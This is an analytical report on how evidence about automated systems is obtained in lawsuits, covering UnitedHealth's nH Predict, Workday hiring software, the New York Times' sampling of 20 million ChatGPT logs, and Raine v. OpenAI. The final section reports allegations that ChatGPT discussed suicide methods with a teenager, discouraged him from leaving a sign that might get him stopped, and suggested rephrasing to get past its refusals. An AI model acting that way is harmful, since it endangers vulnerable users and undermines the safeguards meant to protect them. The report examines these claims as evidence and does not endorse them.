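| The tool | Documents on its design, aims and use, and its developers' names | Its data, rules, source code and medical guidelines |
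| Policies and training | Those for skilled nursing facilities, from 2017 | Those for facilities where it does not use nH Predict |
| Money | Savings it expected on post-hospital care from buying naviHealth | Its overall revenue, profits and value |
| Investigations | Records of government inquiries into AI in post-hospital claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of the coordinators and doctors involved | Records of other naviHealth employees |
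| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and the members' names | No exclusion |
| Decisions to end coverage | Names and contact details of staff involved in 300 patients' cases | The staff in everyone else's cases |

The code stayed secret because the judge considered it irrelevant to the contract claims. Without the code and data, the plaintiffs' experts will struggle to test how changing one detail in a patient's record affects the model's prediction, as journalists did with Rotterdam's welfare model. But a patient could win without that test by showing that staff treated the prediction as the decision.

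The records on staff incentives could matter more for that purpose. Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents, obtained by the news site STAT, set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days. Staff who missed it risked discipline. A coordinator with that target has a strong reason to follow the tool, even if she is formally expected to use clinical judgment. Amsterdam's appeal court considered a similar question about Uber's reviewers and found that their checks were only symbolic.

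UnitedHealth had argued that records from before July 2019 were irrelevant because it was not yet using nH Predict. The judge disagreed because the plaintiffs needed to compare the company's practices before and after. She cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests that the software contributed, but naviHealth took over managing patients' care at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to the software alone.

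The limit of 300 patients was a compromise, because identifying everyone involved would have meant naming thousands of current and former employees. UnitedHealth had separately offered a sample of patients' administrative records. If the records included the predicted date, an expert could use 300 chosen at random to estimate how often coverage ended on that date, to within about 6 percentage points. The order does not, however, require that the patients be chosen at random.

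### The 90% error rate

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate. This widely repeated figure is a reversal rate, not a measurement of the model's accuracy. According to BenefitsPRO (2023), it is the share of denials that federal administrative law judges reversed on appeal. ACSH's *The AIgorithm That Said No* also includes reversals by the insurer itself, and notes that there are no public statistics on the model's accuracy.

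The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Suppose the insurer issues 100,000 denials, and patients appeal 200 and win 180. The appeals show that 180 denials were wrong and 20 were right. Nobody has checked the other 99,800, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

The 0.2% is doubtful too. Healthcare Dive traces it to an analysis of 2021 denials by KFF, a health research organisation, but the figure matches KFF's study of plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, a different kind of insurance. According to Potter, Medicare Advantage patients appealed about 12% of refusals to authorise care in advance in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. If they had won exactly 80%, between 9.6% and 97.6% of all the refusals would have been wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were wrong. These figures cover every insurer and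 many kinds of care, so they do not measure nH Predict either.

A high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate, since it shows that many patients who appealed should have received care. But the rate does not measure the tool's accuracy, because a doctor might wrongly deny care for reasons unrelated to its prediction. To measure accuracy, an expert would have to compare the tool's predictions with how long patients needed to stay. Their actual stays may be a poor guide if the insurer cut some of them short. The contract claims do not depend on an error rate, so the case could end without anyone establishing one.

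### The case in late 2026

UnitedHealth had 21 days to comply with the March order, but the court extended the deadline to 29 April because of the volume and complexity of the records, according to Hilton (2026), in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The two sides then fought over the bids UnitedHealth submits to the government to price its plans. The plaintiffs want to use the bids to help show that customers overpaid for insurance that did not deliver the promised reviews. They accuse the company of refusing to respond unless they accepted a new defence (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026).

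That defence is the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from challenging a regulator-approved price in court. On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add this defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts' evidence (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent all affected customers, and schedules the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may now be later, because the judge told the parties at the September hearing to propose new deadlines.

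### Rejected job applicants

In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in California in 2023, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's hiring software screens out applicants because of their race, age or disability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and was rejected every time. The judge dismissed his first complaint, but in July 2024 she allowed part of a revised one to proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent.

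Mobley's own file can show when each employer rejected him and perhaps what score he received, but not whether the software treats older people worse. Suppose 8% of applicants over 40 get an interview, compared with 12% of younger ones. The gap might come from the software, or from older people applying for more competitive jobs. To tell which, an expert would need the ages and qualifications of many applicants, the jobs they applied for and the results.

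In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. It denies that its software makes hiring decisions, and its customers choose which features to use, so some of the evidence may have to come from employers. In July 2025 the judge ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled the AI features of HiredScore, a company it had bought.

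### Confidentiality and settlement

Companies have reasonable grounds to keep some of this evidence confidential. SAS sells its method, and Houston's lawyers argued that the Constitution does not entitle teachers to put the company out of business. Publishing an assessment's scoring rules can also help people game it. UnitedHealth objected that some older naviHealth records contained the health information of other insurers' patients, which it would have to disclose or pay to redact. Checking documents for confidential legal advice adds to these costs.

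Judges have dealt with these objections in different ways. In Idaho the state had to publish its formula. The Houston judge thought that if a secret algorithm could not meet the minimum standard of due process, the policy should be overturned and SAS allowed to keep the algorithm secret. This would protect teachers from dismissal but tell them nothing more about their scores. A judge can also let an expert examine code under a protective order, but the order may prevent the expert from warning others affected by the system about a serious fault.

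Evidence can stay secret even after a party files it with the court. In August 2024, before any ruling on whether the nH Predict case could proceed, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2024) kept 39 documents under seal. The public has a general right to see court records, so a journalist can ask a judge to unseal them. That right does not normally cover documents that the parties exchange but never file, which make up most of the material in discovery.

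Settlement makes it less likely that this material will become public. The Houston case settled in October 2017 without a trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify, to set up a panel on teacher appraisal, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to AFT, the national teachers' union. The teachers got most of what they wanted, but SAS never had to defend its calculations in open court.

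A judge must approve the settlement of a certified class action, so its terms are usually public, whereas an individual can settle in private. In either case, a protective order may require the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts to return or destroy the confidential documents afterwards. If UnitedHealth settles early, the public may see very little of what it handed over. The public could get its first substantial look when the plaintiffs ask to represent all affected customers, because they will probably have to file some of their experts' evidence with that request. UnitedHealth can ask the judge to seal this evidence.

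## New York Times v. OpenAI: 20 million ChatGPT conversations as evidence

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles without permission and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced passages from them. Other publishers brought similar claims: the owners of the New York Daily News and seven other newspapers, the technology and games publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR), and The Intercept. A federal court in Manhattan handles the cases together. Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang deals with disputes over evidence.

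Through discovery, the publishers obtained 20 million ChatGPT conversations, about 100 times as many as researchers collected from volunteers in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. The process took the publishers about two years, and the two sides still disagree about whether the sample is fair.

### Inspecting the training data

On 23 February 2024 the Times asked OpenAI for documents showing how it had used Times articles in training. OpenAI offered to let the publishers inspect the training data themselves. At a hearing that September, OpenAI told the court it had no tools to search the data efficiently. Wang then ordered a "sandbox", in which the publishers' lawyers and experts could run searches on OpenAI's laptops in a single room in San Francisco.

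The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) complain of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also say that OpenAI's engineers erased programs and search results from one of the machines in November 2024. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive. OpenAI says that no data was lost and that the Times only had to run its searches again.

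Training data can show that OpenAI copied an article, but the publishers needed output logs to show that ChatGPT had displayed any of it to a user.

### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

The publishers asked for logs in May and June 2024. In January 2025, after learning that OpenAI was still deleting conversations, they asked the court to stop the deletions. OpenAI replied that it had no way to keep only the conversations that referred to the publishers' content. On 13 May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered conversations that users had chosen to delete.

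Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) objected in a filing that users own their conversations and must be able to delete them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also publicly criticised the order. OpenAI says it has since restored users' control over their chats.

The two sides were also negotiating over a sample. According to OpenAI, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, arguing that each additional record increased the engineering cost. The publishers accepted this as a first step and reserved the right to ask for more.

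After de-identifying all 20 million conversations, OpenAI proposed to search them itself and produce only those that involved the publishers' work, instead of handing them all over. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. She denied its request for reconsideration in December, and Stein affirmed both orders on 5 January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

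### Why the judges ordered the whole sample

OpenAI's main objection concerned relevance. In OpenAI (2025), its first appeal to Stein, the company argued that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims. The publishers later denied conceding this.

The judges held that conversations containing none of the publishers' text could still be relevant because OpenAI was relying on fair use, an American rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Whether copying is fair depends partly on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original, and evidence of how people ordinarily use ChatGPT is relevant to both. OpenAI now relies on the conversations it had called irrelevant. Its lawyers divide a small number of instances of regurgitation by 20 million to argue that regurgitation is rare.

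On proportionality, OpenAI argued that its own search would be a less intrusive way to find the evidence. Stein replied that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome discovery possible. Wang had also pointed out that OpenAI had spent time and money de-identifying the entire sample. She wrote that OpenAI had either meant to hand over the conversations and changed its mind or never meant to, and that neither "bode well for OpenAI."

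On privacy, the judges relied on de-identification and the protective order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Wang thought OpenAI had not explained how its users' privacy was at risk despite these protections. OpenAI cited an earlier appeal ruling to compare the conversations to wiretapped phone calls. Stein considered ChatGPT users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose calls investigators had recorded, because the users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business.

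That distinction is sound, but people who asked ChatGPT about an illness did not expect a newspaper's lawyers to read their question. They were not parties to the lawsuit and had no practical chance to object. De-identification protects them imperfectly, since someone who describes their job, town and divorce may be recognisable without a name. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* criticised Wang for relying on de-identification. OpenAI (2025) reminded Wang in a letter that the publishers had resisted handing over 82,150 logs of their own use of AI.

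In a letter to Wang, the publishers called OpenAI's concern for privacy a pretext (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued more generally in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company really concerned about privacy would not collect and keep so much data.

OpenAI's proposed search would have exposed far fewer people. But the publishers would have had to trust their opponent to choose the search method and report every match, with no way to check for passages the search missed. The eventual arrangement reduces the intrusion a little, because OpenAI controls access to the conversations and restricts copying and printing of those that aren't directly relevant.

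### The sample in Concord v. Anthropic

Wang also referred to *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers accuse Anthropic of infringing their copyright in song lyrics. Anthropic agreed to produce five million records without filtering them for relevance. OpenAI objected that the case was no precedent for forcing another company to do the same, because Anthropic had volunteered its sample.

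Each record in Anthropic's sample in *Concord* is one prompt and its reply, whereas each record in OpenAI's is a whole conversation. The volunteers in Karnam and colleagues' study averaged about six prompts per conversation. At that rate, OpenAI's sample would contain about 120 million prompt-reply pairs, or 24 times as many as Anthropic's. Whole conversations reveal more about the people who wrote them, but they let an expert check whether a user had pasted in an article before ChatGPT repeated it.

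The smaller sample might miss very rare behaviour. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, which would be about one for every five million prompts. If Anthropic's models reproduced lyrics as rarely, a random sample of five million pairs would have a 37% chance of containing no examples. The true rate for lyrics could be much higher, since people have more reason to ask a chatbot for the words of a song than for an old news article.

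### Problems with the 20 million

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, while its appeal to Stein was pending. It had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or nearly a thousand per conversation. At a hearing in January, Wang called this "mind boggling" and said OpenAI had added layers of redaction "to the point that the data is unusable". OpenAI had described the redactions as "intentionally robust". It produced a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering factual evidence.

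The publishers say that many redactions remain, including some that hide their own names and web addresses. These gaps can hide copied text from a search. If a tool masked one word in 20 at random, about 56% of all 16-word sequences would contain at least one gap, and an exact search would miss those sequences. News articles may be affected more than most text because they are full of the names and places that such tools remove.

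OpenAI also replaced some of the conversations that the parties had selected. According to the News Plaintiffs, it had deleted over a million, about 5% of the sample, before it could produce them. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10%, though these two figures add up to about 9%. Replacing a missing conversation with a random one from the same period does little harm if both are equally likely to contain copied text, but nobody can check that once the original is gone.

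The publishers' expert concluded that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had used retrieval, but the public version of the motion omits the figures. Such a shortage matters most for the publishers' claim that ChatGPT copies their articles when it looks up current news, and less for regurgitation, which does not include text that ChatGPT has just fetched.

The sample covers consumer accounts, so it excludes businesses' Enterprise accounts, as well as programs that use OpenAI's models through its API, the interface for software developers. It also excludes conversations that had already been deleted. The publishers allege that OpenAI destroyed virtually all its API logs. They also allege that it destroyed about a third of users' conversation data in the month after the Times sued, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. They argue that people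 who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete those conversations. That is plausible, but they can't use the deleted conversations to prove it.

### The 88 million older conversations

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, which predate its filter to block regurgitation of books and news articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the same order covered parts of a journal kept by OpenAI's president. A journal can be evidence of what an executive knew or intended, but not of how often ChatGPT copied an article.

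The 88 million logs appear to be two datasets, of 78 million and 10 million conversations. OpenAI had compiled them for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to limit regurgitation, and had assembled the larger one by June 2023. OpenAI had already de-identified both, so the publishers were indignant that it had spent months arguing about how hard it would be to prepare 20 million conversations.

OpenAI had resisted producing the 78 million, arguing that they were incomplete, unrepresentative and drawn from the same body of conversations as the 20 million. In May 2026 it told the publishers that the dataset had been available on the training-data inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers reply that OpenAI had either forgotten this or concealed it. Either way, the publishers could make little use of the dataset without knowing what it contained.

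Logs from before the filter are valuable because they are closer to what the model itself would produce. Once a filter is running, a log with no copied text could mean either that the model has not memorised an article or that the filter stopped it from reproducing one. However, neither of the older datasets contains any conversations that used retrieval.

### The sanctions motion

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct during discovery. They allege that for two years it falsely denied being able to search its training data and logs for their articles. The motion relies heavily on Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who gave the court five written declarations and testified on the company's behalf. In May 2025 he declared that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content and would have to build one. The publishers say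 he contradicted this under questioning in April 2026, when he described the tools built for Project Giraffe.

Most of that testimony is blacked out in the public version, so outsiders can't properly compare the two statements. OpenAI had told the court that it could not search all its outputs for any training data, and that Giraffe was designed to answer a different question. Searching 78 million prepared conversations is different from searching tens of billions in compressed storage. But the existence of the Giraffe tools is hard to reconcile with a declaration that no mechanism existed for searching a large dataset.

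The publishers also allege that OpenAI took no steps to comply with the May 2025 preservation order and kept deleting conversations. Wang has not ruled on this allegation, though she remarked in February 2026 that there was an "ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied. She did find that Monaco was poorly prepared for his first session of testimony, in January, and that OpenAI's objections and his resulting answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, so she ordered a second session.

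OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It responded that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The company said it had spent millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American history. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that OpenAI defended its conduct as routine for a heavily contested case. OpenAI has also accused the Times of deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models.

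A news search covering October 2026 onwards found no ruling on the motion. The publishers want the court to:

- bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations
- find that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" use and regurgitation of their articles
- stop OpenAI from arguing otherwise, and tell the jury about the finding
- make OpenAI pay their costs for the disputed discovery

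To get the harshest penalties for lost data under the federal rules, the publishers must prove that OpenAI meant to deprive them of it. The court can penalise OpenAI for disobeying an order without that proof. If the court penalised OpenAI by finding that regurgitation was substantial and systematic, the finding would settle the issue for the lawsuit, but it would not be a measurement of ChatGPT's behaviour.

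### What the experts counted

OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked Stein on 4 September 2026 to decide major issues without a trial. OpenAI's September brief, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), includes the figure of 24 verbatim reproductions and a rate from each publisher's expert. OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 in a brief on 23 October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

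| Whose articles | Rate in OpenAI's brief | Per million conversations | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the publishers' (OpenAI's expert) | 0.00012% | 1.2 | 24 in 20 million |
| The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 1.1 | Implied: 22 in 20 million |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 0.2 | Implied: 4 in 20 million, or about 22 in 108 million |
| CIR | 0.000008% | 0.08 | Implied: about 9 in 108 million |
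| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.02 | Implied: about 2 in 108 million |

The implied numbers are calculated from the rates. The Intercept's rate would amount to less than half a conversation in 20 million, so its expert must have searched a larger set. Elsewhere, the brief mentions 108 million conversations, the sum of the 20 million and the 88 million.

If each publisher's expert counted only that publisher's articles, their rates add up to about 1.4 per million, close to the 1.2 that OpenAI's expert found. So the two sides seem to roughly agree on how many verbatim passages the logs contain. But all these figures come from OpenAI's summary of the evidence, and the publishers have not made public a count of their own. The publishers are not yet asking for judgment against OpenAI over ChatGPT's outputs because they want the court to resolve the sanctions motion first, according to PPC Land's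 *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026).

Where the brief reports the 24 cases, it doesn't say how many consecutive words must match to count as verbatim. The longest passages it mentions there are 29 and 43 words, about one or two sentences. A low minimum would pick up common phrases and quotations that appeared in many newspapers, while a high one would miss short copied passages. Any test for exact copying would also miss a paragraph in which ChatGPT changed every tenth word, although that would still be regurgitation.

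The Times and the Daily News group have set out a more precise test for a different question, whether OpenAI's training data contained a particular article. After removing quoted material, they count a match if at least 80% of the article's three-word sequences appear in OpenAI's copy and the two texts share a sequence of 16 words. The 24 cases would be much easier to interpret if OpenAI had published a similar definition with them.

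OpenAI's expert also reviewed the 68 alleged cases that the parties' experts had initially identified in the 108 million conversations. He concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. If the 68 include his 24, the older conversations contain at most 44 cases, or 0.5 per million. That is less than half the rate in the 20 million conversations, even though the older ones predate the filter.

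Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The experts may have searched the older conversations less thoroughly. Some of the 24 cases may also have come from retrieval, which the older datasets lack. In that case, ChatGPT would have reproduced even fewer passages from memory.

### How many cases there may have been

Twenty-four cases in 20 million conversations is a rate of 1.2 per million. Because the count is small, the 95% confidence interval is fairly wide, about 0.8 to 1.8 per million if cases occur independently. The 120 million conversations that the publishers originally wanted would have narrowed this to about 1.0 to 1.4, assuming the same rate.

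A tiny rate can still mean a large number of cases. If the sample is 0.05% of the logs that OpenAI retained, there were 40 billion conversations in total, and

40,000 million × 1.2 per million = 48,000 cases

The confidence interval runs from about 31,000 to 71,000. If the sample's share is below 0.05%, the total is higher. These figures are valid only if the sample is representative of the retained logs, and they exclude everything OpenAI deleted.

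The deleted conversations could change the estimate considerably. If a third of all conversations are missing and regurgitation was ten times as common in them, the overall rate would be 4.8 per million, four times the rate in the sample. But for the overall rate to reach even one in 10,000, regurgitation would have to be about 250 times as common in the missing third as in the rest. The alleged deletions are therefore a good reason to doubt the exact figure, but a weaker reason to think that ChatGPT regularly reproduced news articles for ordinary users.

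The choice of denominator matters even more. Most people who ask ChatGPT for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula give it no reason to reproduce a newspaper article. OpenAI says the publishers conceded that only 0.01% of the sample related to their claims. If so, 2,000 conversations were relevant, and 24 cases would be 1.2% of them. That percentage is more useful for judging what happens when a conversation involves the publishers' work, while the percentage of the full sample is more useful for estimating how often users see copied articles.

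### Tests with chosen prompts

Both sides also tested the models directly. The Times had attached examples of the models reproducing its articles almost word for word to its original complaint. According to Insurance Journal (2024), OpenAI called this regurgitation a "rare bug" and suggested that the paper might have manipulated its prompts and picked the best results from many attempts. Courthouse News reported that OpenAI later asked the court to make the Times hand over records of its "failed attempts". The request was reasonable, because ten successes in 20 attempts would indicate a much higher rate of regurgitation than ten in 20,000.

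OpenAI's expert asked the models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 replies. The number of articles limits what this can show, since repeated questions about one article reveal little about the others. At 95% confidence, up to 0.42% of articles could still be reproducible with such prompts, or about 45,000 of the 10.8 million articles the publishers are suing over.

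He then used more than 9,400 prompts designed to force regurgitation of 19 articles, one from each of 19 publications, and extracted an average of 2.3% of each article. Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used over 250 million prompts, and models and settings that are not available in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, they obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those articles.

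OpenAI presents these as tiny amounts, but 2.6% of 10.8 million articles is about 280,000. An average can also be low even when a few cases are serious. If a model reproduced 3.4% of each of 99 articles and the whole of another, the average would be about 4.4%. The full distribution would show whether anything like this happened, but the brief doesn't include it.

The tests and the logs are compatible. The models had memorised parts of some articles, and determined experts could extract them, but ordinary users seldom did. Both kinds of evidence were needed to establish this, since the logs alone might have suggested that the models had memorised almost nothing, and the tests alone that users often received copied articles.

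### What the logs show about current models

The sampled conversations took place between December 2022 and November 2024, as Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025) notes, so they all involve models that OpenAI has since replaced. The litigation may not produce much evidence about newer models. In the related case brought by book authors, Stein struck references to GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and their successors, according to Particle News' *Judge lets authors download and output claims proceed against OpenAI*.

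The old rate could be too high or too low for current models. Larger models generally memorise more of their training data, but OpenAI has had time to improve its filters and train its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. People also use chatbots differently now. An investigator would need recent logs, labelled with the model version and any pages the chatbot fetched, and ideally a record of when a filter changed or blocked a reply.

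Stein's reasoning would help a litigant ask for such logs, because he has accepted that a party can need ordinary conversations as well as suspicious ones, and that de-identification and a protective order can justify producing them. But his decision doesn't bind other judges, and Anthropic's agreement in *Concord* binds nobody else. The public would also learn little directly. In this case, it has the experts' totals but not the 24 conversations. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported in November that Stein had still not ruled on the September motions.

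Large samples could reveal other rare behaviour, such as a chatbot deceiving a user or helping with an attack. If something happens once in a million conversations, a random sample of three million has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. Recognising the example is harder than collecting it, because an expert looking for lies has no equivalent of the original articles used to check replies for regurgitation.

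The expert would probably need another AI model to pick out suspicious conversations. Suppose that model wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In a sample of 20 million, it would raise about 20,000 false alarms, mixed in with the 24 real cases. Reading all the flagged conversations at two minutes each would take a reviewer nearly 700 hours. That is affordable in a lawsuit of this size, but enough of each conversation would also have to be left unredacted for the reviewer to tell the real cases from the false alarms.

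## Lawsuits over deaths: one user's conversations and the company's safety records

A lawsuit over a death usually depends on one person's conversations over weeks or months, rather than the millions of strangers' conversations that the newspapers suing OpenAI needed. The best-known example is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after talking to ChatGPT about it for months. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. Their claims include wrongful death, negligence and defective design.

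### The chats on Adam's devices

Adam's parents got his chats without a court order. According to The Independent, they searched his devices after he died and spent ten days reading thousands of messages. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they argue that without that search nobody would have learned of ChatGPT's role. Other families may find a locked phone or an account whose owner deleted the most important conversations.

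The messages begin in September 2024 and are mostly about homework at first. By late autumn Adam was telling ChatGPT about his anxiety and loneliness, and from January 2025 the conversations included ways to die. The complaint quotes replies in which ChatGPT answered practical questions and offered to help him write a note to his parents. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign so that someone would stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave one.

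This is strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote. In its public statement on the case, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI doesn't dispute the quotations but says they are selective and need context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI filed its formal answer to the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. In it, the company said that a full reading shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

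The family's lawyers also shared an analysis of Adam's account with The Washington Post, and The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* gives some of its figures.

| What was counted | Number | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 | The family |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 | The family |
| Times ChatGPT directed him to seek help | More than 100 | OpenAI |
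| ChatGPT's warnings against suicide | 74 | The family's lawyers, through The Washington Post |
| ChatGPT's mentions of one method | 243 | The family's lawyers, through The Washington Post |

The counts of 74 warnings and 100 times ChatGPT directed him to help may both be right, because advice to talk to a relative might count as the second but not the first. The family's comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChatGPT tends to write much more than its users do, and some of its 1,275 mentions were presumably in the names of suicide hotlines.

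### The self-harm flags

The second kind of evidence concerns what OpenAI's systems detected. According to the complaint, they flagged 377 messages for self-harm but never stopped a conversation, even as the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI recorded these figures at the time. The passage of the complaint that gives them doesn't explain how the lawyers obtained them. It refers to OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that outside developers can also use, so the lawyers could have run Adam's messages through it after his death. In that case, the scores would show only what OpenAI could have detected. To settle this, the family would need the original log entries showing the date, the classifier version, and any action that followed.

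What the scores mean also depends on where OpenAI set its threshold. Of the 377 flagged messages, 181 scored above 50% and only 23 above 90%. A system that reacted only to single messages above 90% would have had few chances to intervene in seven months, whereas one that counted flags per week could have detected the steady rise. But an investigator would need other users' records to find out how many people a weekly count would flag by mistake.

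OpenAI's classifier scored the last photograph Adam sent, which showed his preparations, at 0%. OpenAI has acknowledged that the classifier sometimes underestimates the severity of content, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica. OpenAI also said it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, so even an accurate flag would not have led it to contact them.

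There is better evidence that the system had stored some of the relevant facts. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory recorded that Adam was 16 and that he had called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". Users can view their saved memories in ChatGPT's settings, so the family could have found these entries through his account without OpenAI's help.

### Testing and release decisions

The most serious allegations concern decisions OpenAI made before Adam used ChatGPT regularly. The complaint says OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. It says Altman overruled staff who asked for more time. Fortune (2025) reports that the family's lawyers have said they will prove the company rushed the release.

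So far, the plaintiffs have relied on press reports and public statements. One employee said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether GPT-4o was safe. The company's preparedness team acknowledged that its testing was "squeezed". But that team tests for catastrophic risks, so its admission doesn't establish that anyone skipped a test of how GPT-4o would respond to a suicidal teenager over several months. OpenAI's test plans and results could show whether anyone did.

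The complaint also traces changes in OpenAI's published instructions for its models. ChatGPT originally had to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI told it to give users "a space" to feel heard, and in February 2025 it took the subject off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". Anyone can check the wording, but its effect is harder to establish because OpenAI may not have trained the model on the new instructions immediately. The family says that Adam's use of ChatGPT rose sharply after the February change, but his distress was growing at the same time. An abrupt change on the same date in replies to thousands of other users would be much better evidence that the new instructions affected the model's behavior.

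One argument in the complaint uses evidence from the newspapers' case. At a hearing in June 2025, OpenAI explained how it trains its models to stop before giving certain answers, including copyrighted text. The family argues that OpenAI could have done the same for conversations about suicide. OpenAI's explanation shows that it had a way to make ChatGPT refuse, but it doesn't show that refusing would have been safer for someone in distress.

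*The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), published on the law firm commentary site The National Law Review, predicts that plaintiffs in these cases will seek safety evaluations, records of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and messages about product plans. The Raines should be able to argue that such records are relevant because they claim the product's design was defective. The patients suing UnitedHealth made no such claim, and the judge let the company withhold its source code as irrelevant to a breach of contract. The Raines are also suing ten unnamed employees, whom they intend to identify later.

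### What one long conversation can show

A random sample of conversations is a poor way to follow one person. OpenAI's sample in the New York Times case may have been about one conversation in 2,000. If a user had 1,000 conversations, such a sample would have a 61% chance of including none of them and only a 9% chance of including two or more. Reading a user's whole history shows what the user had already disclosed and how the replies changed.

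The order of the replies matters more than the totals. Suppose a user sends 10 messages about suicide in December and ChatGPT recommends help in 8 of its replies. In April the user sends 100 and ChatGPT recommends help in 30. The number of recommendations has almost quadrupled, but the share of replies containing one has fallen from 80% to 30%. So OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals is compatible with weakened safeguards, and the share of replies recommending help each week would be a better test.

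OpenAI said in August 2025 that some of its safeguards might not work in longer conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2025). That makes the family's account more plausible, but it doesn't prove that length was the problem in Adam's case. He also learned to get past some refusals by presenting his questions differently, which the complaint says ChatGPT suggested, and OpenAI may have updated the model in the meantime.

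An expert could distinguish between these explanations by testing the version of GPT-4o that Adam used. The expert would send it one of Adam's later messages many times on its own, then many times with the earlier conversation and stored memories included. If the model recommended help much less often with that history, the history probably weakened the safeguard. OpenAI would have to supply the old model and the full text it received.

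### Frequency and cause

Measuring how often ChatGPT responds this way requires logs from many people, not just one user's history. Adding up the lawsuits wouldn't help much. These cases came to court because something terrible happened, and a person whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a friend has no reason to sue.

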